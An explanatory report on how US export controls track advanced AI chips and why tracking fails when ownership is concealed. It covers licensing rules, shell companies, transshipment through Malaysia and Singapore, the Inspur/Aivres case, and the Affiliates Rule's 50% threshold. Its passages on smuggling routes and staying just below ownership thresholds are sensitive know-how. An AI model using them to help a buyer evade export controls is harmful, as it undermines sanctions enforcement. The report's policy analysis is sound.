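# How AI chip tracking fails when ownership and trade routes are hidden

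## How AI chips are sold and what a tracking regime records

An AI chip is a processor powerful enough to train or run large AI models. It usually reaches its buyer inside a server, which then runs in a data centre. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most capable chips to China, and because the leading designs are American, the restriction applies even when the chips are outside the United States.

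A government that restricts who can buy AI chips has to know where the chips go after sale. A *tracking regime* is the set of licences, declarations, registers, inspections and technical checks used to find this out. It is meant to catch *diversion*, the movement of a controlled chip to a forbidden user or place. Nobody designed the regime as one system. Most of its documents exist for other reasons, such as collecting duty or getting paid, and each covers only the part of the trade that its author handled.

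### Who needs a licence

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, issues and enforces US export rules. Mondaq's *New Data Center Validated End User Program Creates Pathway* explains that the agency's authority covers exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and transfers to a new user or a new use within a foreign country. A chip made in Taiwan and built into a server there can therefore fall under US rules without entering the United States.

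BIS sorts chips partly by *total processing performance* (TPP), which National Law Review (2026) defines as twice the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, times their bit length. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, counting each multiply-accumulate as two operations. Its TPP, expressed in trillions, is therefore 990 × 16, or about 15,800.

Whether the sale of a powerful chip needs a licence depends on where the chip is going, who will have it and how they will use it. A *destination* control applies to a country. Since 19 November 2026, a seller has needed a licence to send such chips to Malaysia unless the recipient has its headquarters or top parent company in the United States. An *end-user* control applies to a party. BIS's Entity List, for example, names companies and other bodies to which exports need a licence. An *end-use* control applies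 to a purpose, such as supplying a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. BIS places its test of whether a buyer has a Chinese headquarters or parent among the end-use rules, although the test depends on who the buyer is.

The exporter first decides for itself whether a sale needs a licence. If it concludes that none is needed, it doesn't apply, and BIS has no application on file for the sale. Until November 2026, this was normally the case for sales to Singaporean or Malaysian companies with no known Chinese parent.

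The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the first controls on 7 October 2022 to limit China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. On 17 October 2023 it changed the technical thresholds and extended licensing to 43 countries, by the count in Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, partly to stop chips reaching China through other countries. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with exemptions for allies and caps for many others. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule, while the older controls stayed in place, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* records. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy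 for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a default of refusal with case-by-case review for certain exports to China. The current rules date from 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. It formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, adds the data-centre control, and requires licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved parties.

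### One chip, from designer to user

Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, owns no chip factory, so it sends its design and an order to a foundry, chiefly TSMC of Taiwan. The foundry or a packaging company then joins the finished chip to its memory and tests it. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires foundries and packagers to make extra checks. They must presume that certain advanced chips fall under the controls unless they can show otherwise. BIS (2026) lists three ways to show this, which rely on approved designers, authorised designers or approved packaging companies. The foundry's file, the first record of interest to BIS, therefore identifies whose design it made, but the foundry has no reason to record who will eventually run the chip.

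Nvidia then sells the chip to direct customers, which include board makers, distributors, two kinds of server manufacturer, cloud providers, AI model makers and system integrators, according to its report for the quarter to April (Nvidia, 2026). Three direct customers accounted for 64% of the money owed to Nvidia at the end of that quarter. *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (Gao and Hawkins, 2025) reports that Dell, Super Micro and Hewlett Packard Enterprise build servers around the chips and sell them to data-centre operators, directly or through intermediaries. Each sale produces an order and an invoice that name the buyer, so if a distributor buys from a server maker, the server maker's invoice names the distributor.

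Invoices also don't reliably show where chips are shipped. Nvidia reports revenue by the location of its customers' headquarters and cautions that the end customer and shipping location may be different, according to annual report text reproduced in edgar.tools' *Segment Information* (2026). Gao and Hawkins report that Nvidia billed more than a fifth of its sales to buyers in Singapore, while a senior Singaporean official put the chips shipped there at less than 1% of the company's revenue.

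Of all the documents, the end-user statement comes closest to naming the *end user*, the party that finally possesses the chip. In the BIS version, Form BIS-711 or a letter with the same content, the purchaser and the "ultimate consignee" declare who will receive the goods and what the recipient will do with them. The consignee must be the party abroad that will actually receive the goods; *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 3 to Part 748* rules out banks, freight forwarders and other intermediaries. eCFR's *Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser* (2026) requires the signature of an official who has personal knowledge of the facts and the authority to bind the company. The company must promptly send a new statement if the facts or its intentions change.

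The rules for the statement are strict on paper, but the regulation requires it only with licence applications for certain major defence equipment, or when the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asks for it in a particular case. A chip sale that needs no licence produces no such form. A server maker may ask its buyer for a similar promise by contract, but that promise stays in the server maker's own files. A signed form is also only a declaration. BIS tells signatories to disclose anything they do not know, and it does not accept the name and address preprinted on a letterhead as evidence of the signer's identity, the country of destination or the end use.

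When a server crosses a border, the exporter and importer file customs records. An exporter shipping from the United States files an electronic declaration that gives the goods, their value and the consignee. A server that leaves a factory in Taiwan or Mexico goes through that country's export procedure instead, with no US filing. On arrival, the importer makes a customs entry under its own name, and the importer may be a distributor or a logistics firm. Since July 2025, Malaysia has also required a trade permit from anyone exporting US-origin high-performance AI chips from the country or moving them through it, as Profit by Pakistan Today's *Malaysia imposes trade permit rule on U.S.-made AI chip exports* (2025) reports. Chips that are imported and stay in Malaysia don't need this permit.

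One company may own a data centre's building and another the servers inside it. A colocation operator supplies space, power and cooling, and its tenants bring their own machines. These operators may have limited knowledge of who ultimately uses the computing power, Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, says in The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), and most data-centre operators in Malaysia are bound by confidentiality agreements with their clients.

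The last kind of sale is *remote access*, in which the customer receives no hardware. It rents computing capacity and logs in from anywhere, and the documents are a service contract and a bill. BIS used to advise that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes this position, to which the November 2026 rule makes a large exception. Before that rule, a data centre could sign up a customer without creating any record for BIS.

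### Place, owner, controller, user

A government may want to know four things about a chip: where it is, who owns it, who controls the owner, and who uses its computing power. When a large American cloud company runs its own chips in its own building for its own research, all the answers lead to that company. Elsewhere, different parties may own the building, own the chips, provide the security and have access to the computing power. The January 2025 framework split an approval programme for data centres in two partly for this reason, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025).

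Suppose that Alder, an invented company registered in Singapore, buys a hundred AI servers and has them delivered to a rented hall in Malaysia. All of Alder's shares belong to Birch, which is registered on a small island and has no staff or trade. Birch is a *shell company*, meaning a company with little or no business of its own that exists to hold, buy or sell for someone else. Birch belongs to Cedar, a technology group based in Shenzhen. Cedar is the *ultimate parent*, the company at the top of the chain. Cedar's founder owns most of its shares, so she is the *beneficial owner* of Alder, the person who ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on the register. Cedar's engineers log in from Shenzhen and train a model on the servers.

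| Question | Answer in the example | Document that holds the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Malaysia | Delivery papers and customs entry |
| Who owns it? | Alder | Invoice |
| Who controls the owner? | Cedar, and behind Cedar its founder | Company registers in three jurisdictions |
| Who uses the computing power? | Cedar's engineers | Alder's service contract and login records |

Under the October 2023 rules, Alder's purchase would already need a licence because its ultimate parent, Cedar, is in China. But the seller has to identify Cedar to know this. Alder isn't on the Entity List, and the Singapore register shows only its immediate owner, Birch. If the island where Birch is registered keeps its share register closed, the seller can't trace the ownership any further. Birch's existence proves nothing by itself, because ordinary corporate groups often own subsidiaries through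 empty holding companies for tax and financial reasons.

The user is harder to identify than the parent because the customer named in a computing contract may be an intermediary. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) therefore distinguishes the contractual customer, the customer's ultimate parent and whoever benefits from the computing, and treats each as something to establish under the new rule. In the example, a single service contract between Alder and Cedar would be enough to identify the user, but not if there were another reseller between them.

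Suppose Alder then sends the servers on from Malaysia to Shenzhen. Shipping goods to one country and then on to another is *transshipment*, and Malaysia is then the *intermediary jurisdiction*, a country through which chips or contracts pass between the seller and the final user. Transshipment is a normal part of trade, and Singapore's port depends on it. It becomes diversion when the onward shipment needs a licence and nobody has one. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald, who studies the governance of computing power at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes the usual smuggling route. The chips enter a third country legally, a shell company or distributor there re-exports them under new labels, and the shell company then disappears. The import papers on such a route can be accurate without showing where the chips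 are a month later.

### The missing register

No complete public register of AI chips existed at the start of December 2026. Malaysia, one of the main destinations for the chips, cannot compile one even for itself. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told Parliament on 1 December, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He had asked Washington for a list of buyers. His government had approved 117 data-centre projects, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*.

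bdnews24's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026) reports that Johari wants companies planning data centres to disclose the operator, the location and the number of graphics processing units (GPUs, the most common type of AI chip) they will bring in. The requirement would apply only to GPUs under US export controls, and the government does not expect to introduce its data-centre bill until 2027, according to The Straits Times.

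The nearest thing to a register is a set of monthly reports to BIS that the November 2026 rule introduced. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a seller must report the parties to each transaction and their ultimate parents, the destination, any additional end users, the product name, its TPP, the quantity and the date. That covers place, owner and controller at the time of sale, which is more than any invoice does. But the duty applies only to sales into the five newly controlled countries, and only when the sale needs no licence because the recipient is American or has an American ultimate parent. The reports therefore describe the buyers that BIS worries about least, while other sales to those countries are recorded in licence applications. The reports don't require serial numbers, so a report cannot by itself show what became of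 a particular chip. The rule also doesn't cover chips sold before it took effect.

Congress may add a check on location. The Chip Security Act, a bill from May 2025, would require some way of knowing where chips are. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), it would accept site inspections, sworn statements by companies, or signals from the chip itself. Nvidia already offers its customers a monitoring tool, Fleet Intelligence, that can show which country their chips are in, though the company has not said whether the tool would work against smuggling. A signal from Alder's servers would correctly place them in Malaysia but would not reveal Cedar. In early December 2026 congressional leaders agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*,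 but Congress still had to pass that package.

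## Why AI chips were thought easy to govern, and what that argument assumes

Researchers proposed a register of AI chips more than three years before Malaysia's trade minister asked the US government who was buying the chips. They drew on a broader argument that computing power is easier for a government to find, count and withhold than anything else that goes into an AI model.

### Chips compared with data and algorithms

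*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out this argument at length. An AI developer needs data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are information, so once somebody publishes or steals them, others can copy them at almost no cost. Computing power comes from chips, which are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones.

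The paper's argument rests on four properties. Large collections of AI chips are *detectable* because they need a great deal of power, cooling and space. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100s would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chips are *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds one can stop other people from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. They are *quantifiable* because officials can count them and measure their speed and memory. Their *supply chain is concentrated*. In 2020 TSMC had about 90% of the contract market for chips made at 10 nanometres or below, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-centre GPU designs. The paper rates computing power "high" on all four properties and gives no "high" ratings to the other inputs to AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

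The paper claims only that chips are easier to govern than the alternatives, and it lists many reservations. Someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site. Better algorithms make a given level of AI performance cheaper to reach each year. Buyers cut off from chips will smuggle or rent them. The paper also warns that knowing where chips are and who owns them "can only tell a regulator so much", because most AI development happens on rented machines.

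Excludability is the weak point for a tracking regime, because whoever holds a chip decides who can use it. Nvidia can refuse to sell to Cedar, the invented Shenzhen group from the earlier example. But once Cedar's Singapore company, Alder, has the servers, Alder decides who may log in. A government can keep Cedar from using them only if it knows that Alder belongs to Cedar.

Later work has defended some parts of the argument and questioned others. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) answers the objection about better algorithms. It argues that developers with the most computing power will probably stay ahead and can use their lead to build defences, so governing the moving frontier may be enough. It also defends the use of technical thresholds to define an AI chip. Before October 2023, Chinese companies could legally buy Nvidia chips designed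 to fall just under the US limits. The revised limits appear to have covered the relevant chips, and according to the paper "widespread illegal smuggling" then replaced legal avoidance. If that is right, the chips were as quantifiable as Sastry and colleagues had said, and the difficulty moved from defining the chip to identifying the buyer.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) objects that policies that rely on computing power being detectable, excludable and quantifiable assume the necessary controls are feasible without showing that they are. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) reports that methods for enforcing rules through the chip itself are still largely policy proposals. Governments therefore depend mostly on records for now.

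### Two designs for a register

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, designed a system for checking whether anyone had trained a forbidden AI model. Each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the model it was working on, and its owner would keep a record of every training run. Inspectors would take a random sample of chips and compare the snapshots with the records. They can't sample a chip that isn't on their list, so the system needs a directory of every chip and its owner, with no secret stockpiles left out.

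The directory would begin at the factory. In 2023 fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make chips at 14 nanometres or below, few enough for an international body to monitor. The silicon wafers then go to other firms for cutting and packaging. There are more of these firms than plants, so Shavit wants secure, verifiable transport at each step. If anything disappeared, the most recent holder would be responsible. The directory would link each chip's unique number to its final owner once the chip reached them, and would need updating after every resale or loss.

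Shavit acknowledged that the design came late for hundreds of thousands of chips, which sellers had already shipped and governments might be unable to locate. The design also needs the continuing consent of whoever it monitors, and it is meant to monitor parties that would break the rules only if they could still appear to follow them. A large cloud company or a government that has signed a treaty fits that description, but a shell company doesn't, because its owners can abandon it once they have the chips.

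The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, published a simpler scheme to combat smuggling the same year. In *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023), Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald point out that BIS has no reliable way of knowing where exported chips are supposed to be. Without a record, an inspector who finds an empty rack can't tell whether a chip is missing. They propose that BIS collect this information through a licence that it would normally approve. Owners would report when they resold, destroyed or lost a chip, and BIS would inspect a small random sample. Fist and Grunewald estimate that a pilot would cost less than $1 million and a full programme about $11 million a year.

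Sastry and colleagues discuss objections to registers of this kind. A list of who holds how much computing power would be valuable to spies and competitors, and a repressive government could misuse it. They suggest limiting any register to the specialised chips in large data centres, which would leave out ordinary consumers.

Liability is a harder problem. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) repeats the rule that the latest holder is liable for a diverted chip, and argues that this gives every company in the chain a strong incentive to prevent diversion. But the incentive works only on companies with something to lose, such as Dell and Nvidia. Alder may own nothing except its servers, and its parent, Birch, owns nothing except Alder, so once the servers are in Shenzhen, the register would lead BIS to a company with no assets.

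### What became of the proposals

Neither design has become a working register. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (CNAS, 2025), Grunewald and Fist themselves proposed what they called a "leaner" version, which BIS could introduce without more money or new powers. A company would notify BIS within a month whenever more than 100 controlled items changed owner or location, if the change involved a foreign party or place. Controlled items here means those in export category 4A090, which covers computers and circuit boards containing controlled chips. If a server counts as one item, an order of 100 servers with eight chips each, or 800 chips, would need no notice. That is a sizeable gap, since they also warn that smugglers can combine small orders into large clusters once the servers are in China.

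The monthly reports that BIS introduced in November 2026 are closer to this notice than to the original register, because they record sales and don't follow individual chips.

Congress has focused on where chips are. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a forum post whose author claims no legal expertise, quotes the text that a House committee passed in March 2026. That text would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported chips that can show whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. Periodic audits or inventories would qualify. Eastland reports that the bills in the defence package have changed little since, and that Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its location software.

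Proposals for international agreements still depend heavily on records of chip sales. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes looking for unreported chips partly by collecting several years of these records from chip companies, server makers and distributors. The reasoning is that even a secret government programme will probably have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. That seems plausible, but a traceable purchase may lead only to the company that placed the order. The proposal also includes inspections and searches for heat from data centres, which could find an undeclared data centre but wouldn't identify the hidden owner of a declared one.

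### From a few factories to many holders

All these schemes assume that officials can identify each holder after the chip leaves the factory. Because there are only a few producers, officials have a reliable total, which helps them find chips that have dropped out of the records. If the factories have made a million chips and the register accounts for 950,000, officials know they have to look for the other 50,000. A front company like Alder leaves no such gap, because its servers are registered under its own name and the totals match.

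A simple calculation shows how little the early part of the chain can guarantee. Suppose that a batch of servers has five links in its history, and that each link is truthfully recorded with probability 0.9. This figure is an illustration, not a measurement. If the errors are independent, so that a mistake at one link makes a mistake at another no more likely, the probability that the whole record is right is

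0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59.

If each of the five links were right 90% of the time, about four batches in ten would have a false entry. Even if the first two links, where a foundry and a chip designer keep the files, were always right, the share of batches with fully correct records would rise only to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%. For that share to reach 90%, each of the five links would have to be right about 98% of the time.

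Accurate information is also hardest to get about the later links. CNAS estimates that someone can set up a shell company online in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to uncover what it does. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, so CNAS argues that once they have made the checks that protect them legally, they have an incentive to know as little as possible about the ultimate owner.

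Suppose that five documents each name Alder's parent company: the server maker's customer file, the distributor's file, a licence questionnaire, the data-centre lease and an insurance form. If each had an independent 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all five were wrong would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. An official who saw the same parent in all five could be almost certain of it. Independence is a reasonable assumption for clerical mistakes, such as a mistyped address or an old company name, but it fails when someone conceals the parent.

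But the five companies probably all got the name by asking Alder. If Alder falsely told them that its parent was an independent investment company, all five documents repeat the same false answer. Their errors are *correlated*, meaning they occur together because they have the same cause. If there is a 10% chance that Alder lied, there is still a 10% chance that the parent is wrong after the official has read all five documents, because their agreement adds no evidence.

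Correlation between errors can make the whole record more likely to be right. If a single lie were the only possible source of error in the five-link chain, the record would be right 90% of the time instead of 59%. But the errors are harder to find, because the documents no longer contradict each other. They are also concentrated in the sales that matter most. Cedar might own four companies like Alder, each with its own orders and its own apparently unrelated parent. A register could then be right about 90% of all chips and wrong about every chip that Cedar controls. To discover this, an investigator needs evidence that doesn't originate with Alder, such as bank records, a foreign share register or an employee's testimony.

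### A missing chip, a false owner and a hidden user

A tracking regime can fail in three ways, each of which needs different evidence: a chip goes missing, the record names the wrong owner, or the record doesn't show who uses the chip.

| Failure | What it means | What would establish it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip goes missing | The chip isn't where the record places it, and its recorded holder can't account for it | Someone finds the chip elsewhere and matches its serial number, or the holder can neither produce it nor explain its absence | The holder produces the chip, or proves a lawful resale, repair or disposal |
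| Its owner is misidentified | The record names one owner or parent, but another party owns or controls the holder | Share registers, financing documents or testimony show an unrecorded party owning the holder or directing it | Ownership records from an independent source lead to the recorded parent, and so do the holder's money and instructions |
| Its user is hidden | The record leaves out a party that uses the computing power | Login records, contracts or a developer's own files connect the work to that party | Reliable usage records account for the chip's working time and lead to the declared users |

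An empty slot in a rack is weak evidence that a chip has gone missing, because the chip may have failed and been removed. CNAS estimated in 2023 that about 5% of Nvidia's A100 chips might fail each year under heavy use. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 of them would replace around 500 a year. Repair records should explain these absences. If the holder can't explain them, the register has failed, but the chips didn't necessarily go to China. A photograph of a banned chip for sale in Shenzhen suggests that one got there, but without a serial number it doesn't show which holder lost it.

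Chinese customers, a Chinese-born director or an address shared with hundreds of other companies may justify an inquiry, but none of these establishes who controls a company, since plenty of genuine businesses have all three. A tidy ownership chart from the company itself is weak evidence that it is genuine, because a front would have one too. A lender that owns no shares but paid for all the servers and decides who may use them may also have more power over a company than its registered shareholders do.

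A hidden user is the hardest to rule out. Cloud providers often bill by the hour for each chip, so they know how much computing each account has bought, but the account holder may be a reseller. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers registers in which a data-centre operator lists the type, size and project of each job, and concludes that an operator could probably falsify one, for instance by splitting a large job to look like several small ones. A register in which all the hours add up is therefore only modest evidence against a hidden user. Detailed training records that inspectors could test by repeating part of the work, as Shavit proposed, would be much stronger evidence.

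Hiding who owns chips can also help hide where they are going. CNAS summarises a case that The Information, a technology news outlet, reported from procurement documents and interviews with smugglers and industry employees. In this account, a company in eastern China ordered about 2,400 H100s for $120 million through a Malaysian broker, who helped it set up a shell company in Malaysia. The chips spent some weeks in a rented data centre there before going to China. If the account is accurate, an inspector who visited during those weeks could have found every chip in its recorded location, listed under a shell company that existed only to hide the real owner.

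## How export rules decide who a buyer belongs to

A buyer gains little by hiding its owner unless the law depends on who the owner is. Before November 2026, one US export rule depended on where the buyer's ultimate parent had its headquarters, and another on whether BIS had put the buyer on the Entity List. A sale to the same company could need a licence under one rule but not the other, and the seller needed different information to check each.

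### The headquarters test

Since October 2023, a seller has needed a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rules count Hong Kong as part of China. The licence requirement applies however many companies stand between the buyer and its ultimate parent, so in the invented example it still covers Alder, even though the shell company Birch stands between Alder and Cedar.

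The test covers only advanced chips and equipment that contains them, so it leaves out ordinary server processors. It also gives the seller no list of names to search.

The rule's wording is also uncertain. It covers chips supplied "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, which could mean only chips that such a company receives. BIS rejected that reading in November 2026. Holland & Knight quotes its position that the control has always covered purchases on behalf of such a company, including when the company remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. BIS advised companies that had broken the rule under this interpretation to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past data-centre projects "significant but contestable".

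The dispute affects how to read older sales records. Suppose a Malaysian company with no Chinese owner bought servers in 2024 and rented most of their capacity to a Chinese firm. On the narrow reading, the sale needed no licence and the seller's paperwork is in order. On BIS's reading, the sale may have needed a licence, in which case BIS should have received an application.

### Why a listed company's subsidiary could still buy

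The Entity List restricts sales to companies listed by name. A committee of officials from several departments can add a company by majority vote if the committee has reasonable cause, based on specific facts, to think that the company threatens US security or foreign policy. Sellers then need a licence to supply that company, often for any goods under US jurisdiction. BIS generally presumes that it will refuse the licence, according to its announcement of the Affiliates Rule (Bureau of Industry and Security (2025)).

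Until September 2025, BIS used a "legally distinct" standard to decide which related companies a listing covered. A branch is an office of the same company, so a listing covered any branch in the same country, even one that traded under a different name. A subsidiary is a separate company with its own contracts and property, even if one shareholder owns all of it, so a listing didn't cover a subsidiary unless BIS listed it too.

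The standard also limited a listing by country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Expansion of End-User Controls to Cover Affiliates of Certain Listed Entities* (2025), the text of the Affiliates Rule, gives the example of a company listed under China that has a sales office in Malaysia. The listing didn't cover the Malaysian office unless BIS had listed that office too, or there was information that the goods were meant for the company in China.

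A subsidiary could therefore buy for itself but not on behalf of its listed parent. The two purchases can look identical from outside because the order, invoice and customs entry all name the subsidiary, and only people inside the group may know whether its servers are later used for the parent's work. An official who found a purchase made for the parent would see an accurate record of an apparently lawful sale.

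For advanced AI chips, the headquarters test closed much of this gap. Entity List restrictions on a Chinese company did not apply to its Singapore subsidiary, but the subsidiary still needed a licence because its parent was headquartered in China. The gap mattered more for ordinary processors and other goods that the headquarters test does not cover.

### Inspur and its affiliates

Shandong province owns most of Inspur Group, one of the world's largest server makers, which is based in Jinan in eastern China. BIS put the group on the Entity List on 2 March 2023 for seeking US technology to build military supercomputers. The following week, Freifeld and Nellis reported for Reuters that US firms were scrambling to find out whether they also had to stop selling to Inspur's units. The answer mattered commercially because the group's publicly traded subsidiary had sales of nearly $10 billion in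 2021. The Commerce Department said it was reviewing the entry.

The Bureau of Industry and Security added six Inspur subsidiaries to the Entity List on 25 March 2025, just over two years after it listed the parent. Its notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), places five of them under China and one under Taiwan. The parent's 2023 listing didn't apply to sales by companies such as Intel because they were selling to a subsidiary rather than the parent, according to the September 2026 New York Times investigation *How a blacklisted Chinese tech giant kept buying America's best AI chips*.

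Listing companies by name can take a lot of work. In its 2025 entry for one subsidiary, Inspur Electronic Information Industry, BIS recorded eight aliases, including IEIT Systems, and 19 addresses. The Jinan addresses include number 1036 on "Inspur Road", "Wave Road" and "Langchao Road", which look like three versions of one Chinese street name. Screening software that searched for only one version could miss the others.

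Companies also change their addresses. The New York Times reports that within days of the 2023 listing, Inspur registered its main business to a building down the road. A security guard there told a visiting reporter that few people worked in Inspur's office and that the company was really based at the nearby industrial park.

Inspur's American subsidiary, Aivres, has stayed off the list. Soon after the 2023 listing, the sign outside Inspur's Silicon Valley office changed to Aivres, the name of a new US company. BIS left Aivres out of the 2025 additions, and Asia Times reported in September 2026 that it was still not on the list. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (2026) names the seven companies that BIS added on 24 November 2026 over suspected diversion through Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, and Aivres is not among them.

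Aivres's location matters as much as its absence from the list. When a supplier delivers chips to a company in California, the sale isn't an ordinary export because the chips don't leave the country. When Aivres ships finished servers abroad, it needs to consider the export rules, and whether it needs a licence depends largely on the customer and the destination.

From April 2024 to February 2026, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of technology to Southeast Asia, according to trade records that The New York Times analysed with ImportGenius, a data firm. More than $3 billion of this was for computers containing Nvidia's Blackwell chips and other Nvidia equipment. The exports went to data centres and technology firms that serve Chinese companies, including Alibaba and ByteDance.

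These exports may have been legal. The newspaper reports that Aivres appears to be using several loopholes, and that federal officials have begun looking into its business. Inspur and Aivres didn't respond to the newspaper's questions, while Nvidia said it sold to well-known partners who worked with it to follow the rules. If the trade records are accurate, a subsidiary of a listed company exported billions of dollars of AI hardware under its own name.

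The same investigation describes Maginfra, a government-owned Chinese company with no direct link to Inspur on paper. It was founded in 2025, and its address is down the street from Inspur's headquarters. The legal representative of its parent company has held positions at companies affiliated with Inspur's subsidiaries or investment partners. Many of its patents came from inventors who had worked for Inspur. These connections justify an investigation, but they don't prove that Inspur controls Maginfra. In 2026 the US government approved a licence for Maginfra to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, according to documents seen by the newspaper.

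### The Affiliates Rule

BIS decided in September 2025 that listing subsidiaries one at a time was too slow. Its Affiliates Rule extends a listing to any foreign company that is at least 50% owned by listed parties, counting all their stakes together, whether held directly or through other companies. BIS borrowed the threshold from the Treasury Department, which uses it in financial sanctions against people and companies.

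The rule adds together the stakes of listed companies, so if one owns 30% of a buyer and another owns 20%, they reach the threshold together, as The National Law Review explains. If the two owners face different restrictions, the stricter ones apply. Once the rule covers a company, that company's own stakes count as if it were on the list, so coverage also passes down through intermediate companies.

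Suppose BIS has listed Cedar and another Chinese company, Dogwood. Cedar owns 30% of Elm, a holding company in Singapore, and Dogwood owns 20%. Unconnected investors own the rest of Elm and run it. Elm owns 50% of Fir, a Malaysian company that wants to buy AI servers. Cedar and Dogwood together own 50% of Elm, so the rule covers Elm. Because Elm owns 50% of Fir, the rule covers Fir too.

Now suppose Cedar owns 49% of Hazel, another Singapore holding company, and a Malaysian investor owns 51%. The investor leaves the decisions to Cedar, which appoints most of Hazel's directors and provided all of Hazel's money as loans. Hazel owns all of Ivy, which also wants AI servers. Cedar's stake in Hazel is below 50%, so the rule doesn't automatically cover Hazel or Ivy.

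| | Elm and Fir | Hazel and Ivy |
|---|---|---|
| Listed companies' stake in the holding company | 30% + 20% = 50% | 49% |
| Holding company's stake in the server buyer | 50% | 100% |
| Listed companies' economic share of the server buyer | 50% × 50% = 25% | 49% × 100% = 49% |
| Who runs the holding company | Unconnected investors | Cedar |
| Does the rule cover the server buyer? | Yes | No |

The rule covers Fir, where the listed companies have a quarter of the economic interest and no control, but not Ivy, where Cedar has almost half the interest and makes the decisions, because it tests each link against the 50% threshold and doesn't multiply the percentages along the chain. This test is easy to apply once the seller has the share registers, but Cedar can avoid it by giving up a few shares.

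BIS anticipated this problem and treats a large minority stake, or directors who sit on both boards, as a *red flag*, a warning sign that the seller has to look into before going ahead. It can also list a company like Hazel by name, and it asked for comments on whether the threshold should be lower. But a red flag doesn't by itself require a licence, and BIS can list Hazel only if it knows about Cedar's role.

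Ivy might still need a licence for AI chips under the headquarters test, depending on whether Hazel's ultimate parent is the Malaysian investor, who has more shares, or Cedar, which has control. Holland & Knight reads a note to the new data-centre control, part of the November 2026 rule, as requiring companies to consider control as well as ownership. A seller could therefore clear Ivy under the Affiliates Rule and still have to treat it as Chinese under that test.

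The Affiliates Rule covers only foreign companies, so it would not extend Inspur's listing to Aivres even if Inspur owned every share. When BIS lists a company, the rule also doesn't restrict the company's parent or the parent's other subsidiaries, although BIS advises caution when dealing with the parent. So if a government owns a listed company, the other companies it owns don't become restricted as a result.

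BIS lists some addresses because corporate-services or logistics firms there are associated with a lot of diversion. If a company that BIS hasn't named uses one of these addresses, the address alone doesn't bring the company's subsidiaries elsewhere under the Affiliates Rule. BIS reasons that a business may use such an address for its parent company without presenting the same risk. This exception is fair to ordinary businesses, but it leaves the seller to tell them apart from shell companies used as fronts.

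On its own, the rule might not have covered even Inspur's six listed subsidiaries from the start. It would have done so only if Inspur Group owned at least 50% of each, and BIS calls them subsidiaries without giving the size of the stakes. A parent can often control a company with a much smaller stake if the other shares are spread among many small shareholders.

### When the seller can't find the owner

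If a seller knows that a listed company owns part of its buyer but doesn't know how much, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires the seller to find out the percentage, apply for a licence or identify an exception that allows the sale. The licence application has to name the listed owner, describe the seller's checks and explain why they failed.

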